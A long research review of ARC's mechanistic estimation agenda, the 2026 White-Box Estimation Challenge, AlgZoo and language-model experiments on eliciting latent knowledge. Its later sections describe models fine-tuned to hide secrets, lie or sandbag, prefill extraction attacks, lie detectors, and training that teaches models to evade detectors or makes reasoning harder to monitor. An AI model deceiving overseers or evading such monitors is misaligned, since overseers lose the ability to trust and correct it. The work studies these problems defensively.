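AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the rules. An entrant submits a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average value of every neuron. The score is the squared error on the last layer, reduced if the program uses less than its full computing budget. A library counts the arithmetic, so faster hardware gives no advantage. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. The table combines details from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*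 (2026).

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Width | Layers | Operations per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | From 28 May | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | None |
| Phase 1 | 18 June to 31 July | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10<sup>11</sup> | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | Until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | $100,000 |

In every phase, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The top three scores in Phase 1 earn $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, and a separate $10,000 prize goes to the best algorithmic idea. Each prize doubles in Phase 2.

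ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but according to AIcrowd, the best-performing methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

jamesrahenry, who placed 133rd out of 311, wrote an unofficial overview of the published methods, *predicting a network without running*, which explains that the leading ones choose their inputs cleverly. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction has to vary. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, a set called a Kerdock design that covers the sphere extremely evenly. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better with this design than with plain sampling. Other teams first worked out which neurons are always on or always off, then used most of their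 computation on the rest.

Methods that only push formulas through the layers did worse. One team replaced the approximations in the standard method with exact values measured on its own test networks, and this version would still have placed only about fifth. Another version, with exact values for every statistical property the team could name, would barely have tied for second. This suggests that better implementation wouldn't have overcome the limits of this family of methods at that depth, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of mechanistic methods. Two teams also found that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 improved their results threefold, and jamesrahenry knew of nobody who could explain why.

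The Kerdock design also fits poorly with ARC's idea of a mechanistic method. It involves no random choices, but it uses the same directions for every network, so it uses the weights only to compute outputs. Christiano and colleagues foresaw this loophole in 2022. Scoring a contest on accuracy for a given amount of computation doesn't distinguish such a method from one that provides an explanation.

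The published methods may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1* repeats one entrant's count of 1,405 graded entries, of which 864 scored better than the entrant's own and almost none came with a description. The organisers removed two entries from the top of the public leaderboard whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. They grade each entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, and when they announced Phase 2 they were still re-evaluating entries and had not named any winners. The leading entries generally relied on sampling, but it isn't settled whether the winning ones did.

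For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. jamesrahenry's measurements showed formulas and sampling performing almost equally well at the size used in Phase 1, but at width 1,024 formulas still did better beyond 48 layers. A network of that width with only 16 layers should therefore favour formulas. If formulas win, that will support what Wu and colleagues found about width, but it won't overturn the Phase 1 result, because ARC chose the new shape with its own methods in mind. A participant expected AIcrowd to announce the winners on 15 November.

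The prizes for algorithmic ideas will be weaker evidence. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards them at its own discretion, mainly for new mechanistic ideas, and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. ARC could therefore award one for a mechanistic idea even if all the accuracy prizes go to sampling methods.

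ARC also wanted to find out how much of this work language models can do, and encouraged entrants to use them. jamesrahenry says that in nearly all of the late write-ups, language-model agents ran most of the experiments under human direction. The narrower goal helps here because an agent can try thousands of small changes to an estimator and get a score for each, whereas nobody in 2022 could have scored an attempt to define a heuristic explanation.

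### Was 2025 the fastest year?

Eric Neyman wrote in *ARC progress update* that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He credited most of this to the new goal. ARC previously had no standard for deciding whether an estimation method was good enough, but now it could check a method by proof or experiment.

The history of cumulant propagation supports him. In 2023, ARC was still asking applicants to help repair it. By May 2026, ARC had a version with proven accuracy on wide random networks, published code and large measured gains. Within months, the contest results showed its limits on deep networks. Little else in the agenda had been open to that kind of outside test.

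But Neyman's claim is an insider's judgement, and nobody outside ARC could check the results when he made it because ARC hadn't published them. A narrower goal also makes progress look faster. The new principle avoids having to define a good heuristic argument by leaving "mechanistic" undefined, and the finished results don't address how to find explanations. So Neyman may well be right that results came faster, but those results don't show that ARC was approaching a solution to ELK any faster.

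### A step towards ELK or a substitute for it

In the SmartVault, the catastrophe detector might be a person who watches the predicted video and returns 1 if the diamond is missing. A perfect solution to the matching sampling principle would accurately estimate how often a plan leaves the pedestal visibly empty. But if a thief leaves a convincing fake, the detector returns 0, so the designers could not learn of the theft from the estimate, even though it is correct about the detector.

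This is the first of the two problems with Neyman's scheme, which he mostly set aside. In a footnote, the Alignment Research Center proposed to handle it with mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). The designers would make the detector good enough that the model could fool it only on purpose, then explain why it normally returns 0 in training. A second function A(*x*) would return 1 whenever the detector returned 0 for an unusual reason, and training would minimise:

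𝔼<sub>*x*∼D</sub>[max{C(*M*(*x*)), A(*x*)}]

The model would then have to look safe for the usual reason. But this brings back Matolcsi's objections to MAD, and ARC has since mostly put that method aside.

ARC can still argue that the new goal is a step towards ELK, because both need the same kind of explanation. If π captures enough of a network's structure to answer random questions about it, π probably also captures whatever distinguishes a real diamond from a fake. But it is hard to write a question that would extract this information, because every question in the matching sampling principle is the average of some computation that people can already write down, such as what the camera will show. People can't write down a computation that reliably answers "Is the diamond still there?", which is why they need a reporter.

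The two goals stay connected because G must be mechanistic. An accurate estimator that explains nothing would still help with rare catastrophes if a trusted detector can recognise them, but it would be no use for ELK. The leading methods in Phase 1 were mostly estimators of this kind. For now, the new goal is a substitute for ELK in the sense that ARC can succeed at everything it currently measures without learning how to recognise a fake diamond. To show that the goal is also a step towards ELK, ARC would have to explain a trained network in a way that distinguishes between two causes of the same picture. None of the results from 2025 or 2026 is an attempt at this.

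## 2026: what ARC cannot yet explain in trained networks

ARC's estimators work on wide random networks because the weights have no special structure. Each neuron adds up many small effects with random signs, and most of them cancel. With 256 effects of equal size, the total is typically about 16 times as large as one effect. Gradient descent can adjust the weights until all the effects have the same sign, which makes the total 256 times as large as one effect. An estimator that ignores small correlations makes little error in the first case and a very large one in the second.

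An estimator for a trained network therefore needs information about what training did. Wu and colleagues think this probably requires access to the training process or, if an adversary chose the weights, to how the adversary chose them. ARC calls this information *advice*. It serves as π in the matching sampling principle, and ARC doesn't yet know how to write it for even a tiny trained network.

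### Networks small enough to print on a page

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Some are transformers and others are *recurrent* networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The tasks fall into four families, and ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the right answer is the first position.

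ARC thought that ambitious interpretability researchers had worked too much on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone hoping to explain a language model completely should be able to explain AlgZoo's networks first. In the second-largest task, the input numbers follow a normal distribution and the right answer has a mathematical definition, so researchers avoid two of ARC's other problems, describing real data and deciding what counts as good behaviour.

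For ARC, explaining one of these networks means deducing its accuracy from its weights. If the network chooses among ten positions, 10% is already a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very crude one. ARC judges better estimates by comparing their squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation, and by measuring their total surprise in bits. It claims full understanding only if the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC generally considers this harder than matching sampling.

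| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | A full explanation |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | An estimate that roughly matches sampling, and probably a full explanation |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | An account of five neurons, but no estimate that matches sampling |

### The ten-parameter network, step by step

With only two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network has two hidden neurons, *p* and *q*, which start at 0. It updates both each time it reads a number, and at the end it turns their values into a score for each position.

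ARC also built a version by hand that is easier to follow than the trained one. When it reads a number *x*, it computes:

new *p* = ReLU(−*p* + *q* + *x*)

new *q* = ReLU(*p* − *q* − *x*)

The first position then scores *p* − *q* and the second scores *q* − *p*. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the first step, *p* = 3 and *q* = 0. After the second, *p* = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and *q* = ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, the scores are *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

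The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights are less tidy. ARC explains its accuracy as follows:

1. Picture every pair of inputs as a point on a plane. Because the network uses ReLU and has no constant terms, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin.
2. Within each wedge, the second score minus the first is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge.
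3. In four wedges, it is enough to check which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger. This guarantees that the answer is right everywhere in the wedge.
4. In the other two, the answer would always be right if *a*₀ and *a*₁ were equal. They differ by about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048.

The network therefore goes wrong only in two thin slivers next to the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the two numbers are almost the same. Together the slivers span about 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate should be:

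1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction takes only a few operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing *a*₀ with *a*₁ in the four easy wedges, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training probably had to produce the two near-equalities, in which case it applied about as many bits of selection. ARC's claim to fully understand the network depends on this approximate judgement.

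### Where the method stops working

Checking all six wedges takes little computation, but the number of such regions grows exponentially with depth. For a much deeper network, the checks would require more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling. ARC avoided this problem for the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries among the regions. For the 432-parameter network, it had to look for meaningful quantities in the hidden neurons, as interpretability researchers usually do.

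ARC worked out what several of the network's neurons compute. Neuron 2 holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if all the earlier numbers were negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. After the sequence 3, 1, 5, the two neurons would hold about 3 and 2. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a running maximum, and two of these leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because, when the omitted number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

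But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. ARC's description of the five neurons is only approximate, and ARC had no way to account for the errors, which matter more in the more complicated neurons. So ARC can measure the 95.3% figure but can't deduce it. ARC said that even matching sampling would be "a major research breakthrough" for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo.

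ARC invited others to try the 432-parameter network. To make sure a method doesn't succeed by luck, ARC suggested averaging its error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. At least two readers published partial analyses. One found a formula that closely matches the values of four neurons, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour. Martin Keane found that the network makes no mistakes if every input except the largest two is set to zero. He also noted that once someone knows which neurons are active at each step, the remaining calculation is linear and standard tools can analyse it. Keane wasn't sure he had done what ARC asked, and an analysis of this kind still has to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy. Later in 2026, Christiano wrote that he didn't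 think any existing approach to interpretability could handle the AlgZoo models, and that explaining them would be a huge milestone for ARC.

ARC beat sampling on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have 327,680 weights, but can't match it on a trained network with 432 weights. The trained network is also very narrow, with 16 hidden neurons, and in effect ten layers deep, because it reads ten numbers in turn. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks even when the weights are random, or on narrow ones when the answer has to be very precise. AlgZoo is good evidence that ARC can't yet explain small trained networks, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from training.

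### What the advice might look like

Mike Winer's overview for ARC, which presents his own views rather than ARC's, is a frank account of what is missing. He lists four ingredients that the plan needs and a fifth that he considers optional. The first, a wide range of mechanistic estimators, is the most advanced, but he says ARC still learns important lessons from every new kind of computation it studies.

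The second ingredient is a way to identify structure and turn it into advice. One of Winer's examples shows why an estimator needs this. Suppose we want to compare how many numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> have an even number of prime factors and how many have an odd number. Give each number a score λ(*i*) of +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd. The quantity to estimate is the average:

*S* = (1/2<sup>30</sup>) × Σ λ(*i*)

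A simple estimator assumes that the scores average 0 and that one number's score gives no information about the others. If there is time to check *m* numbers, it adds up their scores and divides by 2<sup>30</sup>, not by *m*, as in Neyman's example with 100 inputs. Winer allows it to pick the *m* numbers at random, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest resemble them. This clarifies "mechanistic" a little more than the rough test of avoiding random sampling does.

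The estimator could still be badly wrong, because mathematicians have proved that the scores average close to 0 but not that they are unrelated. If they are related, the no-coincidence principle implies that some argument explains how, and the estimator could receive that argument as advice. In a neural network, training creates the relationships that the advice has to describe.

Winer's best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This is a poor measure of structure because a random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it. *Sophistication* is closer to what ARC wants. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has low sophistication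 because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can describe.

The same idea could apply to weights. A trained network is extremely unusual among all networks of its size, but it may be typical of some much narrower set. If the advice describes that set, an estimator that works on typical members should also work on the trained network. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, and ARC knows much more about how to solve those.

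AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set, illustrates the difficulty. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all of its weights. In one sense that is a complete description, but using it means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

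He describes this part of the agenda as full of "half-baked thoughts", which he attributes to ARC not fully understanding even one non-trivial problem. He thinks finding a good toy example would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The idea of sophistication gives a reason to think that suitable advice could exist, but it provides no method for finding the narrower set, which AlgZoo suggests is hard to find by hand even for a network with 432 weights.

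### Recording structure as it forms

ARC hopes to find the structure by watching the network train. Its plan has four steps:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as training adds it to the weights.
2. Turn each piece of structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Use the estimator and a description of the inputs to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

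ARC thinks that waiting until training ends to explain a network can't work in the worst case, though it would be simpler. If someone obfuscated the weights as thoroughly as the circuits in ARC's work on backdoors, studying the weights would reveal nothing about the algorithm inside. But an observer who followed all of training could have recorded each part of the algorithm before it was hidden.

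Watching could also give the estimator the same knowledge as the model, because each fact the model learns would be added to the advice. Winer imagines a model that has learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. People who don't know this can't recognise the danger in a plan that uses those chemicals, but an estimator that has received that fact could include the damage in its estimate.

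Winer thinks it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is honest by design. He expects that, for economic reasons, developers would use the second model to align the original network and then deploy the original.

The argument from obfuscation shows that finished weights could be impossible to read, but not that gradient descent makes them so, and ARC's researchers thought in 2024 that ordinary training was unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation. Watching training is therefore necessary only for someone who wants a worst-case guarantee, as ARC does. Access to training also doesn't solve the problem of recognising structure. AlgZoo would be a convenient place to try watching training, since anyone can save 432 parameters at every step. But ARC's published analysis starts from the finished weights, and ARC calls that analysis a warm-up for the more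 automatic methods it wants.

Winer sees a connection between watching training and the idea of sophistication, though he says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection. A reliable description of a network's structure may require a record of how the network came about, and that description may itself be a list of programs that would produce the network.

### The parts that ARC has left for later

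The third ingredient is a way to deal with real data, such as the questions people will ask a future chatbot. ARC has hardly worked on this, but Winer says the problem has gone from one nobody knew how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions. ARC would still need starting assumptions about what the distribution of inputs could look like. Winer also notes in a footnote that the claim that data is safe to learn from samples has an exception when someone has poisoned the data.

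The fourth ingredient is an alignment target. ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or states of the world, are. The function may be slow and impractical. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. He says the best current plans combine two kinds of deference. A *corrigible* AI defers to what its users decide later, while under *indirect normativity* it defers to its own best guess about what an idealised version of them would decide. Winer prefers a modest version that leaves hard questions to the user's future self, much like the one in the ELK report.

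An AI scored on the user's later judgement could earn a high score by influencing that judgement instead of improving the world. Winer thinks that if ARC's tools work at all, they could train a model to follow either kind of plan, but ARC hasn't worked out how and won't be able to test it for years. Useful work also requires someone who understands both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment, and he says few people do.

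The optional fifth ingredient is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which ARC has mostly put aside. Winer believes it would solve both deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, and many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it. It makes sense to study first why models get a low loss, because recognizing that a model did well for an unusual reason requires knowing the usual one. But ARC still has no precise conjecture about anomaly detection to test.

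*MAD Agenda*, an undated post on a personal website outside ARC, aims to propose mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress on anomaly detection. Its author was still defining the problems and planned to look for collaborators once that was further along. The project may eventually supply the kind of statement Winer found missing, but it isn't evidence that anomaly detection works.

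### From an average output to a truthful answer

The goal of ELK is different from accurate estimation. The table lists each of Winer's ingredients next to what the SmartVault's designers would need from it.

| Ingredient | What the SmartVault's designers would need |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Information about one particular plan, not an average over many |
| Structure turned into advice | An account of everything the predictor has learned, including concepts that people don't have |
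| Real data | A description of the world in which the vault, the thieves and the cameras exist |
| Something to align to | A score that depends on the diamond and not on its picture |
| MAD | A test of whether the picture of a diamond has its usual cause |

The mismatch in the first row is that estimating an average is useful when there are too many inputs to run, but ELK asks about a single plan. The designers can run the predictor once on that plan and see the exact video it predicts, so estimating the output adds nothing. The estimator helps with ELK only if its advice also reveals what the predictor knows about the diamond.

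AlgZoo contains a small example of how this could happen. The 432-parameter network outputs only the position of the second-largest number, but the sum of neurons 2 and 4 is roughly the largest number so far. Adding the two values is therefore a kind of direct translator for one question. ARC's researchers could find it because they already knew what a maximum was and could check their reading against the sequence. In the hard cases of ELK, the predictor's concepts may be unfamiliar and nobody can check the answer.

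The last two rows contain ELK's original difficulty. Winer still values anomaly detection because it might distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because someone has hacked the cameras. If ARC leaves anomaly detection out, the scoring function has to make that distinction, and he considers the scoring function even more neglected. So ELK needs either anomaly detection or another way to tell the two worlds apart.

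In 2026, Christiano described the remaining work in stages. ARC is now working on computational facts, such as a network's accuracy, which have exact definitions. It would next turn to things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. Finally, it would try to refer to something hidden, for instance by defining the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what the cameras record. He had some ideas about why this should work, but said they were far from a complete explanation.

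## 2022 to 2026: what experiments on language models achieved by other routes

Researchers can also work on ELK without explaining networks the way ARC wants to. Since 2022, several groups have taken language models with billions of parameters that contain information that they leave out of their answers, and measured how often a method elicits it. The drawback is that the experimenters must already know the answers to score the methods.

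### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Collin Burns and others introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for knowledge in a model's activations without using any human answers. The researchers turn each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and run the model on both. They then train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, to output the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₀ that the two statements are true. Training minimises:

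(*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₀)²

The first term is 0 when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 1/2. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. The method looked promising for ELK because training never rewards the probe for matching a human answer. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used this method as the starting point for its own work on ELK.

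In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and others showed that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking what the model knows. Suppose half of the questions end with an irrelevant word. A probe that outputs *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₀ = 0 when the word is present, and the reverse when it isn't, has a loss of exactly 0. So does a probe that tracks any other yes-or-no feature of the question in the same way. In their experiments, the method found probes that tracked irrelevant words, and others that tracked the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt, which is close to what a human simulator would report.

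The same year, Alex Mallen and others *fine-tuned* language models (trained finished models further) to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained probes on contexts in which these "quirky" models answered truthfully, then tested them on the contexts containing "Bob". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, so the model usually still represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one. EleutherAI later used quirky models to test anomaly detection.

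Fabien Roger and others built something closer to the SmartVault, also in 2023. Each of their four text datasets includes several measurements meant to show whether an event happened, but tampering sometimes makes all of them indicate an event that didn't happen. The task is to distinguish these cases from those in which the event did happen. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable score.

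Researchers kept looking for methods that need no human answers after contrast-consistent search was criticised. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, presented a new label-free algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. It did about as well as training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging which answers are helpful. They also used it to train a chat assistant that did better than a similar one trained with human supervision.

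But the tests may have been too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets often lack prominent features that a method could mistake for the truth, whereas real data has many. This repeats Farquhar's objection. They built datasets with three such realistic difficulties and tested both label-free methods and training on easy questions to answer hard ones. They reported in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that no technique reliably did well on all three, even when they combined the two approaches.

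### Models that keep a secret

From 2025, much of the work used models with a planted secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three families of them:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- User Gender models answer questions as if they know the user is a woman (or a man), but deny knowing this when asked.
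- Side-constraint models follow an extra instruction in the prompt, written in an encoding called Base64, and refuse to reveal what it says.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret, with or without an extraction method. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately used a weaker auditor because the people and tools that oversee the most advanced models may also be less capable than those models.

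The most effective method is the *prefill attack*, in which researchers write the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This doesn't require looking inside the model. With prefill attacks, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the User Gender and side-constraint models. The exact wording made a large difference. When Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings on the User Gender models, success ranged from 44.6% to 88%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

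Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings on the Taboo models, and all of them scored 0%. They traced this to the fine-tuning, which had strongly suppressed the secret word in English. They did notably better when they asked for the word in another language. Each model had learned not to produce one English word, which is a much shallower form of concealment than a general policy of hiding what it knows.

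Methods that read a model's internal activations had mixed results. The *logit lens* converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would output if it stopped there. In a Taboo model hiding the word "smile", *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) found that the word's probability clearly peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never said it. In the later experiments with three families of models, the logit lens and similar tools usually helped the auditor, though less than prefill attacks did. Activations from the original models, before fine-tuning, gave almost no help, so the useful signal came from the secret.

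These tools largely failed when someone asked the Taboo models directly for the word. Cywiński and colleagues explained that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations. An earlier draft of their paper had reported much better results. In that version, almost all the fine-tuning examples were about the secret, which left unusually readable traces in the activations. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat.

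Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, conclude from cases like these that a successful extraction shows mainly that the model was weak if it reveals its secret after a few turns of conversation, and that a failed extraction shows nothing if fine-tuning has destroyed the knowledge. They therefore built models that find security flaws in code but report only those a weaker overseer would also find, and that resist extraction better than earlier models did. This setup is closer to ELK because the overseer really can't find the hard flaws. The experimenters can still grade the answers because they took the flaws from existing records.

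Some groups look for a general way to make models honest rather than a way to extract one secret. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared such techniques on a range of dishonest models. Two simple ones worked best: fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty.

In all of these experiments, the secret is something people already have words for. The human simulator described in 2021 is a different problem because it isn't hiding anything. If training never connected the model's knowledge to its words, an opening such as "My secret is:" won't change its answer.

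### Training one model to read another

An *activation oracle* is a reporter in nearly the sense of 2021. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they take an activation *v* from the other model, scale it to the length of the oracle's own activation *h*, and add the two:

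*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

The oracle then answers the question as it would any other prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's standing instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to give the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the activations used in training came from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle had not been trained to read planted secrets.

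The oracle still beat the best earlier methods that use the model's internals, scoring 59% against 52% on side constraints and 21% against 4% on Taboo words. It also matched or beat the best prompt-only methods on two of the three families. It needed only a single question, whereas the earlier methods needed pipelines tuned by hand for each task.

Karvonen and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which they fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people and gave each model only a person's name. The oracle had to work out facts such as the person's favourite food from the activations. It was right about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle on the open models. The fine-tuned models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked an open question, so the oracle missed most of what they could state when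 asked. However, the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that their knowledge was fragile.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong and answers even when it has little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also found that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right.

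A more basic problem is that the oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle that does this is close to a human simulator, since it reports only what a careful reader could have learned from the text. The tests with invented biographies rule this out, because their text contains only a name, and the oracle's scores on those tests are low. Most training questions don't rule it out, so a low training loss can't show whether the oracle has become a human simulator, the same difficulty Christiano and colleagues had with the SmartVault.

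A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs no questions with known answers. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both models started as exact copies of the model under study, so they first learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

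This is nearly the same as the most popular idea from ARC's prize contest, which was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, the descriptions get better at predicting what the model will do but also contain more details that the context doesn't support. A different training signal, based on the whole range of activations that could fit a description, kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details. The experiments don't show the weakness ARC pointed out, which was that messages could be hidden in consistent stories.

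Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal latent knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose something the model silently made up. Every score rose early in training, but some fell as training continued. Rewarding reconstruction therefore does not always produce the information an overseer wants, and designers need a separate test to decide when to stop training.

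### Lie detectors, and models that may not be lying

Lie detection is easier than building a reporter, because a lie detector only has to determine whether the model believes what it has just said. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this dependence on belief makes detectors difficult to test. A model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or be producing the sentence by reflex.

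They surveyed seven families of test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For example, on new tasks, Cywiński's User Gender model for women assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. They therefore trained 13 models that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Their better gender models used the planted belief in 78% of such cases.

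The table shows how three detectors did on models prompted to lie and on these 13 models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model gives its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
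| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans to "yes" or "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues found that prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, across 31 models of very different sizes. That is encouraging, but they didn't test whether the same holds for trained lies. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the gender behaviour, so the fine-tuning itself probably made that behaviour harder for the probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues also reran an earlier study of the Apollo probe, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected a discrepancy in the study's code, the probe caught 73.2% of lies at the same false alarm rate.

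The best detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. But it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the belief. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but might contribute to a wider audit.

Reading a model's written reasoning serves much the same purpose as ELK, as long as the reasoning is complete and people can follow it. However, Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning models don't always give an accurate account of how they reached an answer, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

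Training a detector on more kinds of lies hasn't solved the problem either. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations that can lead models to lie. They fine-tuned models on half of the types of lie to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but was 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning. Transfer depended on surface similarity between the lies. A detector trained on models denying they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

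Simply asking a larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This is the best result in these studies, but the labels behind all these figures are uncertain. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them with full information, and Hopkins and colleagues say even their best labels are hard to trust.

Developers could also use a detector during training and penalise whatever it flags. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, the training examples didn't come from the model's own current outputs, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Detectors that perform near chance on lies a model was trained to tell fall far short of the first condition.

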